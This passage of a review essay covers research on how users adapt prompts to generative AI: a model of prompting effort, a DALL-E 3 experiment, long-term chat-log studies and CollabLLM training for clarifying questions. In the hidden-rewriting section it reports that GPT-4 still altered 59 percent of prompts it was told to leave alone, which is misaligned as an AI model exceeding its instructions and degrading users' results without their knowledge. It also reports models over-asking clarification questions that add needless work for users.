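The paper includes a small mathematical model of why people adapt. In this model, θ is the capacity of the AI model (in assistance games it stood for the user's goal), s is the user's skill at prompting, and x is the effort they put into their prompts. Capacity and skill range from 0 to 1. The quality of the picture is:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Quality rises with effort, but each additional unit adds less than the one before, and the result never quite reaches 1, a perfect copy. Each unit of effort costs the user k. They choose x to make Q − kx as large as possible, so they stop when a little more effort would add only as much quality as it costs. This gives:

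x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs) and Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

where x* is the best amount of effort, ln is the natural logarithm, and Q* is the quality that results. The formulas apply when θs is greater than k. Otherwise effort isn't worth its cost and the user makes none.

Take a user with skill s = 0.5 and an effort cost of k = 0.1:

| Model capacity θ | Best effort x* | Quality Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
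| 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 3.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 3.47 | 0.75 |

Suppose an upgrade raises capacity from 0.3 to 0.5. If she kept her effort at 2.70, quality would rise from 0.33 to 0.49, so the model contributes about 0.16. But effort now achieves more, so she increases it to 3.67, which raises quality to 0.60 and contributes about 0.11. The replays measure these same two contributions.

Now suppose capacity rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If she kept her effort at 3.66, the quality of her picture would rise from 0.67 to 0.77. Instead, she cuts her effort to 3.47 and gets a quality of 0.75, which is still better than before the upgrade. She loses 0.019 in quality but saves effort worth 0.020.

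A better model makes each unit of effort more productive, which gives the user a reason to put in more, but it also brings the user closer to a perfect copy, which leaves less to gain from further effort. Effort rises with capacity only while θs is below e·k, or about 2.72 times the cost of effort. For this user, effort peaks at a capacity of about 0.54.

The December 2025 version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* states without qualification that the best effort rises as models improve. This contradicts its own appendix, which gives the contribution of changed effort, for a small improvement in capacity, as:

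P = k/(θ²s) × [1 − ln(θs/k)]

The bracket becomes negative when θs exceeds e·k. In the journal version, the researchers wrote instead that the best effort "may change", which is correct.

The exception applies widely. Jahani and colleagues assume that effort is almost no burden, because typing another prompt is quick, and the smaller the burden, the sooner effort starts to fall as the model improves. If k is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the upgrade from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the best effort from 18.1 to 12.9. For a small upgrade to draw half its benefit from added effort, as in the experiment, θs would have to be only about 1.65 times k, making prompting a large burden relative to what it achieves. That may be realistic for paid participants with 25 minutes, but it doesn't fit the assumption that effort is almost no burden.

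It also changes the meaning of one of the paper's formal results, that adjusting effort widens the differences between users because the most skilled users improve further. The proof requires θs to be more than about 7.4 times k. In that range, all users reduce their effort after an upgrade, and the differences widen because less skilled users lose more quality as a result. The experiment showed no reliable pattern of this kind in either direction.

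Users wrote longer prompts for DALL-E 3, which suggests that this upgrade increased their effort, if word count is a fair measure of effort. The next upgrade may not have the same effect. Some people write terser prompts after months with a chat tool, and falling effort is one possible reason.

### Hidden rewriting

Developers might try to automate the work users do to adjust their prompts. DALL-E 3 attempted this by having GPT-4 rewrite prompts to be longer and more detailed than most people would type. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58 percent of the benefit of the better model (95 percent confidence interval 40 to 76 percent). DALL-E 3 users whose prompts were not rewritten scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, but those whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher.

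The researchers read some of the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4, which had never seen the target, had often added details or changed phrases in ways that led away from it. A participant who wrote "white background" because the target had one could end up with a textured background that GPT-4 had added to make the image more attractive.

Participants in this group and the other DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts of about the same length. This group apparently put in similar work and got less benefit from it. Hidden rewriting can also make a tool harder to learn. If someone changes one word and the picture changes in five ways, they can't tell which changes came from their word and which came from GPT-4.

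The comparison probably understates the harm from rewriting, because GPT-4 still altered 59 percent of the prompts it was told to leave alone, though more lightly. On a scale where 100 means identical text, those prompts scored 77 on average against their originals, compared with 44 for prompts with the standard rewriting.

### What copying leaves out

Like the tangram games, the copying task gave people a fixed target, so they didn't have to decide what to make. Keeping the target on the screen throughout removed much of the gulf of envisioning. People still had to find words that would make the model produce that picture, so the task could measure specification alignment with unusual precision. But any change of goal counted as a mistake. If the novelist had been copying a cover with a body in the pool, her empty pool would have lowered her score.

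The copying task also made prompt rewriting look its worst. A rewriter has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out, and when someone is copying a picture, only one guess is right for each missing detail. Someone with a vague aim may be happy with many different guesses. The novelist's first prompt was "cover for a crime novel set at a swimming pool". A rewriter might have added an indoor bath, night-time or a single wet towel, and any of these could have given her an idea. By her third attempt she wanted a screen print in flat colour, and a rewriter that added "dramatic lighting" would have undone her work.

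Jahani and colleagues tested a more open task in the summer of 2025. They asked 1,857 new participants to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The three tools and the rules were the same as before. With no target to compare the logos with, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, choose the better of two logos for the same brief, almost 21 million times. They turned its choices into a strength β for each logo, such that logo i beats logo j with probability:

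exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

DALL-E 3 raised the average strength of logos by 0.81, enough for a logo to win about 69 percent of comparisons against an otherwise equal one. In the replay, the model accounted for 93 percent of this gain and the changed prompts for only 7 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. DALL-E 3 users had again written prompts about 25 percent longer, adjusting as much as the people copying pictures, but this had almost no effect on the scores.

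The paper's second formula, for tasks with no perfect result, fits this pattern. It sets quality at log(1 + (θ + s)x), where x is effort, so effort always rises with capacity. But for a small upgrade, added effort accounts for only k/(θ + s) of the gain, or 10 percent if capacity (θ) and skill (s) are both 0.5 and the penalty per unit of effort (k) is 0.1. Nobody measured these quantities, and the researchers offer both formulas only as illustrations.

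Rewriting did no measurable harm to the logos. It increased the gain from DALL-E 3 by an estimated 3.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.6 to 12.1 percent. This fits the idea that rewriting suits vaguer aims, but it would also fit if rewriting had no effect on logos.

The logo results suggest that the longer prompts hardly mattered to an outside judge who had only the brief. They don't show whether those prompts helped participants get the logo they wanted, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they had wanted their logo to look like or whether they had achieved it. Someone who used ten prompts to move a pine tree to the left because she liked it there may have come much closer to her own intent without winning any more comparisons. A prompt rewriter could also produce a logo that the judge preferred but the designer didn't recognise as hers.

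The researchers also had people compare about 19,000 pairs of logos, and for several briefs the participants agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. The researchers took this as a reason to rely on the language model's judgments, since it can apply one standard to millions of pairs. But that standard may not represent people's preferences, and when people disagree this much about which logo is better, the designer's own view seems the more useful measure of alignment.

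### Rewriting in 2026

OpenAI still uses language models to revise image prompts. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a 2026 guide for software developers, explains that when an app generates images in conversation, the language model handling the conversation, such as GPT-5.5, "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The developer receives the revised text in a field called "revised_prompt", which OpenAI's technical reference, *Images*, lists as an optional part of an image result. The app's users see the text only if the developer chooses to display it.

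DALL-E 3 returned its revised prompts in the same way to the researchers, who kept them hidden as part of the experiment. If a developer displayed them, users could correct them. The novelist could delete "dramatic lighting" before her next attempt or pick up a term she hadn't known, but she would also have a paragraph to read every time she wanted a picture. The experiment doesn't show whether people would bother to read the revised prompts, or whether seeing them would have recovered the lost 58 percent.

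That figure may not apply to current tools. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger language model than GPT-4 and may be better at recognising when a prompt is already precise. According to OpenAI, the conversational version also accepts earlier pictures as context and lets people edit an image over several turns, so they can now reasonably type a request like "make the book open".

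## Copilot and WildChat: whether users keep learning over months

People in the DALL-E experiment adapted their prompts within 25 minutes, but nobody checked whether the new habits lasted after the session. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, argue that single-session studies miss much of what happens as the novelty wears off and people customise a tool, find other uses for it or give it up. Longer studies are rare because researchers have to keep the software running and the participants interested for months.

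Chat logs are a cheaper way to follow people over time. Most of the conversations in them are about factual questions, coding, shopping and other general topics, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people learn to make pictures or stories.

### Six months of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, from April to September 2024. The logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers left out everyone who had used Copilot between January and March and assumed that most of the rest were new. Because most people used Copilot on only a few days, they made sure to include enough regular users by picking about 250 people active on one day, about 250 active on two, and so on up to 50 days or more. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day to represent all users.

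Hicke and Tomlinson used the length of users' sentences as a rough measure of complexity. They used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify each user's goal and whether the conversation completed the task. They then split each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last.

Individual users changed little, with their message complexity rising by 6 to 10 percent and their task completion by 0 to 2 percent. Over the same period, the changes across all users were about three times as large. The differences between light users (active on up to 10 days) and heavy users (26 days or more) were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals. Heavy users wrote longer sentences and completed more tasks, and already behaved differently from light users early on.

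Heavy users therefore probably didn't gain most of their skill by practising on Copilot, but they may have gained it elsewhere. ChatGPT had been public for more than a year by then, and someone new to Copilot could have been using ChatGPT since its release.

The completion figures are the weakest part of the evidence. When the two researchers labelled 300 conversations by hand, they agreed on only 62 percent. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52 percent and with the other on 39 percent. The sample had equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partly completed and not completed, though most real conversations fall in the first group. The researchers estimate that agreement would be 72 and 81 percent with a realistic mix. Many of the conversations labelled incomplete contained only a greeting such as "Hi", with no real task. A higher completion rate may therefore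 reflect more definite requests rather than better answers.

Sentence length is easier to measure but is a poor measure of skill. The novelist with the swimming-bath cover could greatly improve her prompt by replacing "glossy" with "flat colour", without making it much longer. Averages can also hide learning if some people start writing more and others less, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

### How newcomers can make a population seem to learn

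Suppose 100 people use a tool in April and write sentences of 10 words on average. In September they still use it and still average 10 words, but 100 newcomers who average 14 words have joined them. The average for all users has risen from 10 words to 12, although none of the original users write longer sentences than before.

Hicke and Tomlinson found evidence of this on Copilot. They compared people who started at different times but were active on only one to four days, and so had little time to change. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same ways that the whole population changed over the six months.

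New users can also make a population seem to get worse. In its March *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand users' prompts to its assistant Claude. The average fell from 12.2 years in November 2025 to 11.9 in February 2026. Meanwhile, coding work was moving to other Anthropic products, and new users were bringing more casual requests, such as sports results. The averages alone therefore can't show that Copilot's users were learning or that Claude's were forgetting.

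### Phrasing that settles within a few sessions

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studies how individuals word their requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People could use these models for free on the website Hugging Face if they agreed to share their conversations. The study covers 139,535 sessions by 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024.

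Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first prompt of each session and separated the request from the phrasing around it. In "Please write a Python program", "Please" is the phrasing and the rest is the request. One user began two sessions with "please" and a third with "i need". After that, the user dropped these openings and started with the request itself, often followed by an instruction such as "simple words only".

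The researchers turned each request and each phrasing into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does with pictures, and counted it as a new type if it differed enough from everything that user had written before. For regular users, they fitted these formulas to the average number of types after i sessions:

Types of request ≈ 0.645i + 0.898

Types of phrasing ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

People kept finding new things to ask for but mostly asked in the same few ways. The formulas give about four types of request and two types of phrasing after five sessions, and about 14 types of request but only three or four types of phrasing after 20 sessions.

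Part of this difference comes from language itself, because there are far more things to request than ways to phrase a request. But a shortage of options can't be the whole explanation, because it would have led everyone to similar phrasing. Users instead became more consistent in their own phrasing without moving toward a shared expert style. On a scale where 0 means identical, different users' phrasings were about 0.156 apart on average, and this gap did not shrink with experience. One user's successive phrasings were only 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

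Users were also much more likely to reuse words from their first five sessions. People who had used "help" in those sessions used it in 17 percent of later first prompts, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. Across the 13 words and phrases tested, people who had used one early were 5.7 to 49.4 times as likely to use it later as people who had not. For comparison, the ratio for the letter "b" was 2.2.

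Zhu and colleagues call this priming, meaning that early choices shape later ones. A simpler explanation is that polite people say "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gives each person a baseline tendency to use each word. But whether someone said "please" in their first five sessions is also fixed for each person, so the model can't reliably separate the effect of early use from a habit the person already had. The researchers accept that their logs can't establish causes, but the habit is stable under either explanation.

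WildChat also doesn't identify people reliably. It has no accounts, only a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled code for an internet connection. Two people in one household can share an address, and one person can appear as two after changing networks. Treating several people as one would probably make phrasing look less stable than it is, while splitting one person in two would shorten their recorded history.

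The regular users are also unusual. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 95 percent of users in a later version of WildChat had only one conversation. Zhu and colleagues required at least four sessions per person, so their results describe only the few users who came back.

### When the model changes

People phrased their prompts less consistently when they moved to a new model. WildChat offered only GPT-3.5 at first and fully added GPT-4 in October 2023. For 246 people who used both, Zhu and colleagues compared how much phrasing varied within the last few GPT-3.5 sessions with how far it shifted between those sessions and the first few GPT-4 sessions. The shift was clearly larger, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, which is similar to the variation among beginners.

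Zhu and colleagues interpret the change in users' phrasing after they switched to GPT-4 as a return to exploration. This evidence is useful because nobody in the DALL-E experiment switched models. However, the comparison shows only that users moved away from their old phrasing, which would also happen if they adopted one new phrasing and kept to it. Users also chose when to try GPT-4 and may have saved different tasks for it, which could also explain the change.

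When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that after a major update, the system should adapt to users' established style where it can.

More recent logs also show people changing as the tool changes. Karnam and colleagues collected the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, covering December 2022 to January 2026. The range of topics per person grew, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Copilot users, by contrast, covered roughly 10 to 30 percent fewer different tasks and subjects in the last part of their histories than in the first. The ChatGPT users were more committed, with at least 100 conversations each, and the researchers could follow many of them for about two years.

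The share of conversations in which people took up at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. This doesn't show that people became more willing to follow suggestions, because the share would also rise if conversations grew longer or ChatGPT made more suggestions. The distinction matters in creative work because a suggestion can change the piece itself. A writer who accepts more plot ideas because the tool offers more of them may move away from their original idea without having become easier to persuade.

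### Why longer-tenured Claude users succeed more often

One finding seems to contradict the idea that users' habits are stable. In Anthropic's sample of conversations from one week in February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

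Longer-tenured users might bring easier or more suitable tasks. When Anthropic compared people within the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, the gap shrank to about 3 points. After also adjusting for model choice, type of use and country, it was about 4.

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that people get better at using Claude through practice (learning by doing). It also gives two other explanations: early adopters may have been more technical to begin with (a cohort effect), and people for whom Claude worked badly may have left (survivorship bias).

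Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 70 percent of their conversations and half in 60 percent, for an average of 65. After six months, 40 of every 50 people in the more successful half remain, but only 10 of every 50 in the other half. The remaining users average 68 percent, 3 points more than the newcomers, although nobody has improved. Comparing users within the same task doesn't remove this effect, because skilled and unskilled users can bring the same task.

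The other logs make selection more plausible. Copilot's heavy users already differed from other users early on. In WildChat, people who kept using the service had varied the phrasing of their first few prompts more than those who left within a handful of sessions.

Users' skill can also come from knowing the subject they are working on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. If early adopters have more of this knowledge, they could succeed more often without having learned much about Claude.

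Still, the Copilot results don't rule out learning on Claude. Some of Claude's users had nearly three years of experience, compared with at most six months in the Copilot study. Good prompting may also improve results more with a more capable model, as it did with DALL-E 3 when people were copying pictures. To measure learning directly, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up, including those who later quit, and compare their early and late results on similar tasks.

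### Requests that leave the action unsaid

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The share of task requests that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarize", fell from 62.9 to 48.0 percent, the largest shift reported for prompts as a whole. People increasingly typed a fragment such as "to English", or pasted in a text and left ChatGPT to infer the task.

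Some of these prompts came mid-conversation, where earlier messages make the action obvious. Among opening prompts alone, the drop was 12.2 points, so longer conversations don't explain most of it.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users now specify less because they trust the system to infer the rest. Their measure supports the claim about trust better than the claim about specifying less, because it records only whether a prompt names an action. The novelist's "cover for a crime novel set at a swimming pool" names no action, so it would count as implicit even if she added the white tiles, the winter and the year 1963. An image generator has only one obvious thing to do with a description, so she doesn't need to write "draw".

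The result is therefore compatible with the longer prompts in the Midjourney and DALL-E studies. It is also compatible with *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which reports, from a reading of only 30 pairs of prompts, that instructions tended to become more specific over time.

The comparison doesn't show whether any individual changed. ChatGPT gained many users between 2023 and 2025, and Šekrst and Karlić say their design can't separate newcomers from people who adapted. The share of prompts with polite words such as "please" also fell, from 16.2 to 10.9 percent. If individuals keep their phrasing as consistently as the WildChat users did, newcomers may account for much of that decline. A preliminary sample from online forums where people discuss prompting showed the opposite trends.

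### Creative writing, text generation and images

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their Copilot analysis on WildChat conversations up to August 2024, and some of their results concern creative tasks. In these results, "text generation" includes any request to write or edit something, such as an email, and "creative writing" covers stories, poems and songs.

| Measure | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
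| Text generation as a share of all tasks, start to end of the period | 6.1% to 11.6% | 22.8% to 55.3% |
| Creative writing as a share of light users' conversations | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Creative writing as a share of heavy users' conversations | 6.4% | 14.9% |
| Heavy users' lead over light users in completing text generation | +4.6 points | −2.2 points |
| Heavy users' lead over light users in completing image creation | +0.3 points | +0.5 points |

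Text generation became more popular on both Copilot and WildChat, but on Copilot this was mainly because of newcomers. Individual heavy users of Copilot also requested more text over time, while middle and heavy users requested fewer images.

On Copilot, heavy users' completion rate was 19.3 points higher than light users' for summaries, but barely higher for images. Experience with a chat assistant may not help much with making images. The completion label may also be too crude to show any benefit, since a task can count as complete even if the image isn't the one the user had in mind.

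Some WildChat users had the chatbot write their image prompts instead of learning to write them themselves. One template, which tells the chatbot to turn a short concept into a detailed Midjourney prompt, accounts for 145,547 conversations, or 4.55 percent of the later, larger version of the dataset. People who used it left to the chatbot the adjustment that Don-Yehiya and colleagues observed in Midjourney's own users. Anyone who pasted in the template every time would also look extremely consistent in a study of phrasing.

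Zhu and colleagues tested whether people phrase creative requests differently from their other requests. They measured the distance between each user's average phrasing for creative writing and their phrasing for everything else. This distance was roughly 30 percent greater than for a random handful of the user's sessions, and about the same as for coding. For emotional support requests, it was nearly twice the random level. People seem to adapt their phrasing somewhat to creative work, but the researchers didn't report whether this phrasing settles sooner or later than their other habits.

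### Fast adjustment and slow habits

These stable habits are compatible with the quick changes in the Midjourney and DALL-E studies, because those studies tracked repeated attempts at one picture, while Zhu and colleagues counted only the prompt that opened each session. If the novelist began every project with one vague line and then revised it four times, their method would record no change, even though she adjusted within each project.

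Much of what people learn during a task is also useful only for that task. The white tiles won't help with the next book cover. The term "screen print" could help, but only if she remembers it and wants that look again.

People also have less reason to improve between tasks than during one. The DALL-E experiment paid extra for close copies, but at home people often stop at a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Zhu and colleagues point out that chatbots give a plausible answer to almost any prompt, so someone who gets a mediocre summary may assume that the tool can't do better. A wrong picture is easier to notice, and the user will correct it, but she can't tell from the corrected picture that a different first prompt would have saved three attempts.

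If people carry skills from one task to the next, they should need fewer attempts. Copilot users who were active on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time. They may have written better first prompts, brought simpler tasks or given up sooner. The logs don't show which, because they don't record what users wanted. A researcher could give illustrators a similar brief every month and count how many attempts each illustrator needs to make a picture they accept, though a drop in attempts could also be because the illustrators had become easier to please.

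Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers intervene during the first few sessions, before habits form, by showing new users several ways to make the same request. Later, a tool could alert users when they have used one phrasing for many different tasks and offer an alternative. The researchers haven't tested either idea, and they warn that some people keep to a routine on purpose.

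## CollabLLM: training a model to draw out what the user wants

Chat logs suggest that many people keep opening with the same kind of incomplete prompt for months. The tool can still get the missing details by asking for them. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this. Their method scores a reply by how the conversation is likely to go afterwards.

### Why models answer at once

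Ordinary training on human feedback scores each reply by itself. If a user types "help me write about optimism", a complete essay looks more helpful than a question about tone, because the question's benefit comes a turn or two later, after the reply has been scored. A model trained on such scores learns to guess details the user left out.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. No model asked for clarification more than about 5 percent of the time when it was told to answer the same questions. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers, but they did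 not compare models with different training.

A newer model asked for clarification more often, but mostly about facts. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be*, a research agent built on GPT-5.4 asked on 13 to 18 percent of queries that lacked scope, technical terms and preferences all at once. Two smaller agents almost never asked. When only the user's preferences were missing, which in this study meant things like the criteria or format for an answer, the GPT-5.4 agent asked at most 2 percent of the time. This matters for creative work because preferences can make up most of the user's intent.

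### From a hidden goal to a reward

CollabLLM trains a model in simulated conversations. For document writing, the goal of each conversation is an existing article from the website Medium, which is hidden from the model being trained. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. Its prompt contains the article and instructions to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, avoid copying the article, and end the chat when it has what it wants.

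To score one candidate reply, the system does the following:

1. It continues the conversation from that reply, with the simulated user and the model taking turns. A window, w, limits how many turns it looks ahead, because playing every conversation to its end would cost too much. Wu and colleagues set w to 2.
2. It repeats this to get three different continuations.
3. It scores each continued conversation as a whole.
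4. It averages the three scores.

The average estimates the multiturn-aware reward (MR) of the reply:

MR(m) = E[R*(t | g)]

Here m is the reply, t is the conversation including a possible continuation, and E means the average over continuations. The conversation-level reward, R*, has three parts:

R*(t | g) ≈ S(d, y) − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S measures task success by comparing d, the document the conversation produced, with y, the goal article. The middle term penalizes length, because the user has to read or write every token. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so the penalty for 2,000 tokens is 0.2. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the assistant engaged with the user.

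Wu and colleagues used these rewards to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. For the first training set, GPT-4o wrote several replies at each turn, and the MR ranked them. One version of CollabLLM learned to imitate the top replies. Others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked reply in a pair more probable relative to the other. In online DPO, the model then writes and ranks its own replies, so it also learns from the kinds of conversation it now has. After training, the model replies without running any simulations.

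### A draft or a question

The numbers in this example are invented. The user has typed "help me write about optimism", and the model has two candidate replies, a full draft and the question "What tone would you like?" A judge who saw only these replies might rate the draft 0.8 for helpfulness and the question 0.3. With three simulated continuations each, the scores could look like this:

| Reply | What happens next | Task success | Length penalty | Judge | Total |
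|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Too solemn; two full rewrites | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Draft | One rewrite, then small changes | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Draft | The guessed tone happens to suit | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Question | "Light, with a story"; the draft fits | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| Question | A clear answer; one change to the draft | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
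| Question | "Not sure"; the draft is a guess | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The draft averages 0.57 and the question 0.91, so training would make the model more likely to ask the question. Comparing only one continuation of each could have given the opposite result, because the draft's best continuation scores higher than the question's worst.

The question has the higher average here mainly because the judge scores it higher. The judge's scores account for 0.27 of the 0.34 difference between the two averages, and the shorter conversations account for the other 0.07. The finished essays are almost equally close to the goal.

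Wu and colleagues compared reward methods on two replies to a request for code that splits a text file into words. One reply provided code immediately, with unrequested steps such as deleting common words. The other was a question about which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. A judge scoring helpfulness rated the code higher. The multiturn-aware reward (MR) was much higher for the question, especially when calculated over a window of two or three turns.

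### What the training changed

Wu and colleagues tested the document-writing models with simulated users whose goals were Medium articles:

| Model | BLEU | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
| Base, prompted to be proactive | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| CollabLLM after online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, here the goal article. Interactivity is a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged with the user. Both are scored out of 100.

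The gain in BLEU is modest, and telling the base model to ask questions achieved 2.8 of the 4.6 points. The interactivity rating doubled, but the judge was instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so the rating mainly confirms that the training produced the behaviour it rewarded. Putting the table's averages into the reward formula gives an improvement of about 0.46 from interactivity and 0.05 each from BLEU and length, so the judge's rating accounts for more than four fifths of the total improvement.

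BLEU and interactivity don't always rise together. A version trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning method, had the highest BLEU, at 38.5, but an interactivity of only 78. BLEU is also a narrow measure of writing. Two good essays on optimism may share hardly any phrases, so a simulated conversation could produce a good essay that scores poorly.

### Eight exchanges with 201 crowd workers

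Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the base model, the proactively prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which model it was. They rated the interaction every three exchanges and the document at the end.

CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the base model. It cut time by 15.6 percent compared with the proactive prompt. Users rated its documents 8.5 out of 10 on average, and 57 percent rated theirs at least 9, compared with 39 percent of the base model's users. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, ratings of CollabLLM rose while ratings of the base model fell.

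Participants' comments help explain the ratings. One person complained that the base model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while the proactively prompted model was criticized because it "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM was also repetitive, though less so: one participant had to repeat information already given. Its knowledge was also too old to help with a recent sporting event. Another participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". For that person, the questions did more than uncover what they already wanted, although the training had rewarded only that.

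These results are better evidence than the simulated scores, because people judged documents they had asked for. But the study's procedure favoured an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, participants answered at least six planning questions about their piece. Someone writing a cyberpunk mystery, for example, might have to say who the detective was and what crime needed solving. The instructions then told them to keep these notes to themselves, share them gradually and make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions. Participants therefore started much like the simulated user, with a plan they had mostly not shared, whereas a writer who starts without a plan has less to tell the assistant.

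Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, even if they were happy with the first draft, so the study provides little evidence about people who would rather have an immediate answer.

### When a question isn't worth asking

A model that asks more clarifying questions will also ask unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues gave the version of CollabLLM trained on coding a mix of clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. For instance, after a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child.

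| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Base | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues average accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous questions, giving the two equal weight, and CollabLLM scores higher than its base model. If asking an unnecessary clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often in actual use only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. The share may well be higher than that in creative work. But some ambiguous requests may not need a clarifying question, because a user who wants a quick birthday limerick, for example, may be happy with any good one.

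Later work distinguishes how often a model asks from how well it chooses when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions about 86 percent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84 percent of all cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they chose correctly. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as the model asked more questions, results often levelled off or got worse while the user's work kept increasing. In *LHAW* (2026), among trials in which the model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 percent and Gemini models asked too little in 31 percent.

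One way to train a model to ask better questions is to reward it only for the information it gets from them. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) did this for image requests in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, without using a judge to score engagement. They withheld up to 15 details of a long photograph description from a model and rewarded it for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. Training raised that share from 28 percent to 78 percent. When the model couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

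In a study with 76 people reproducing pictures, users of the trained model answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished sooner and got somewhat closer to the target. But they read and wrote more in total, about 267 words per picture instead of 195, because each question was longer and drew a longer answer.

### Simulated users and real ones

Training with people in every conversation would be slow and expensive, so these methods depend on how well a language model can stand in for a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 283 people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, following the format of the CollabLLM writing study. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. For one copy, a language model played the user from written instructions, as in CollabLLM. For another, they used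 a user model that they had first fine-tuned on real people's messages from WildChat.

At each turn, participants chose between replies from two assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 percent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 percent. On a separate test based on WildChat conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had its largest advantage in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. Maths and coding showed no reliable difference.

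Suh and colleagues' result shows that high scores with a role-playing user can disappear with real people. Their role-players were too orderly and cooperative, and using a larger model for the role didn't reliably help. This doesn't overturn CollabLLM's result with crowd workers, since the two studies used different assistants, rewards and judges. Their simulated users also had different information: Suh and colleagues' had a one-line summary of an intent, while CollabLLM's had a whole article.

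*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found the same excess of cooperation when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users showed little frustration or ambiguity, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users with varied profiles can be a cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. These findings could both hold, since a simulated user may be good enough for ranking finished assistants but bad for training them, because a model in training has thousands of chances to learn the simulated user's quirks.

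### A goal that can't change

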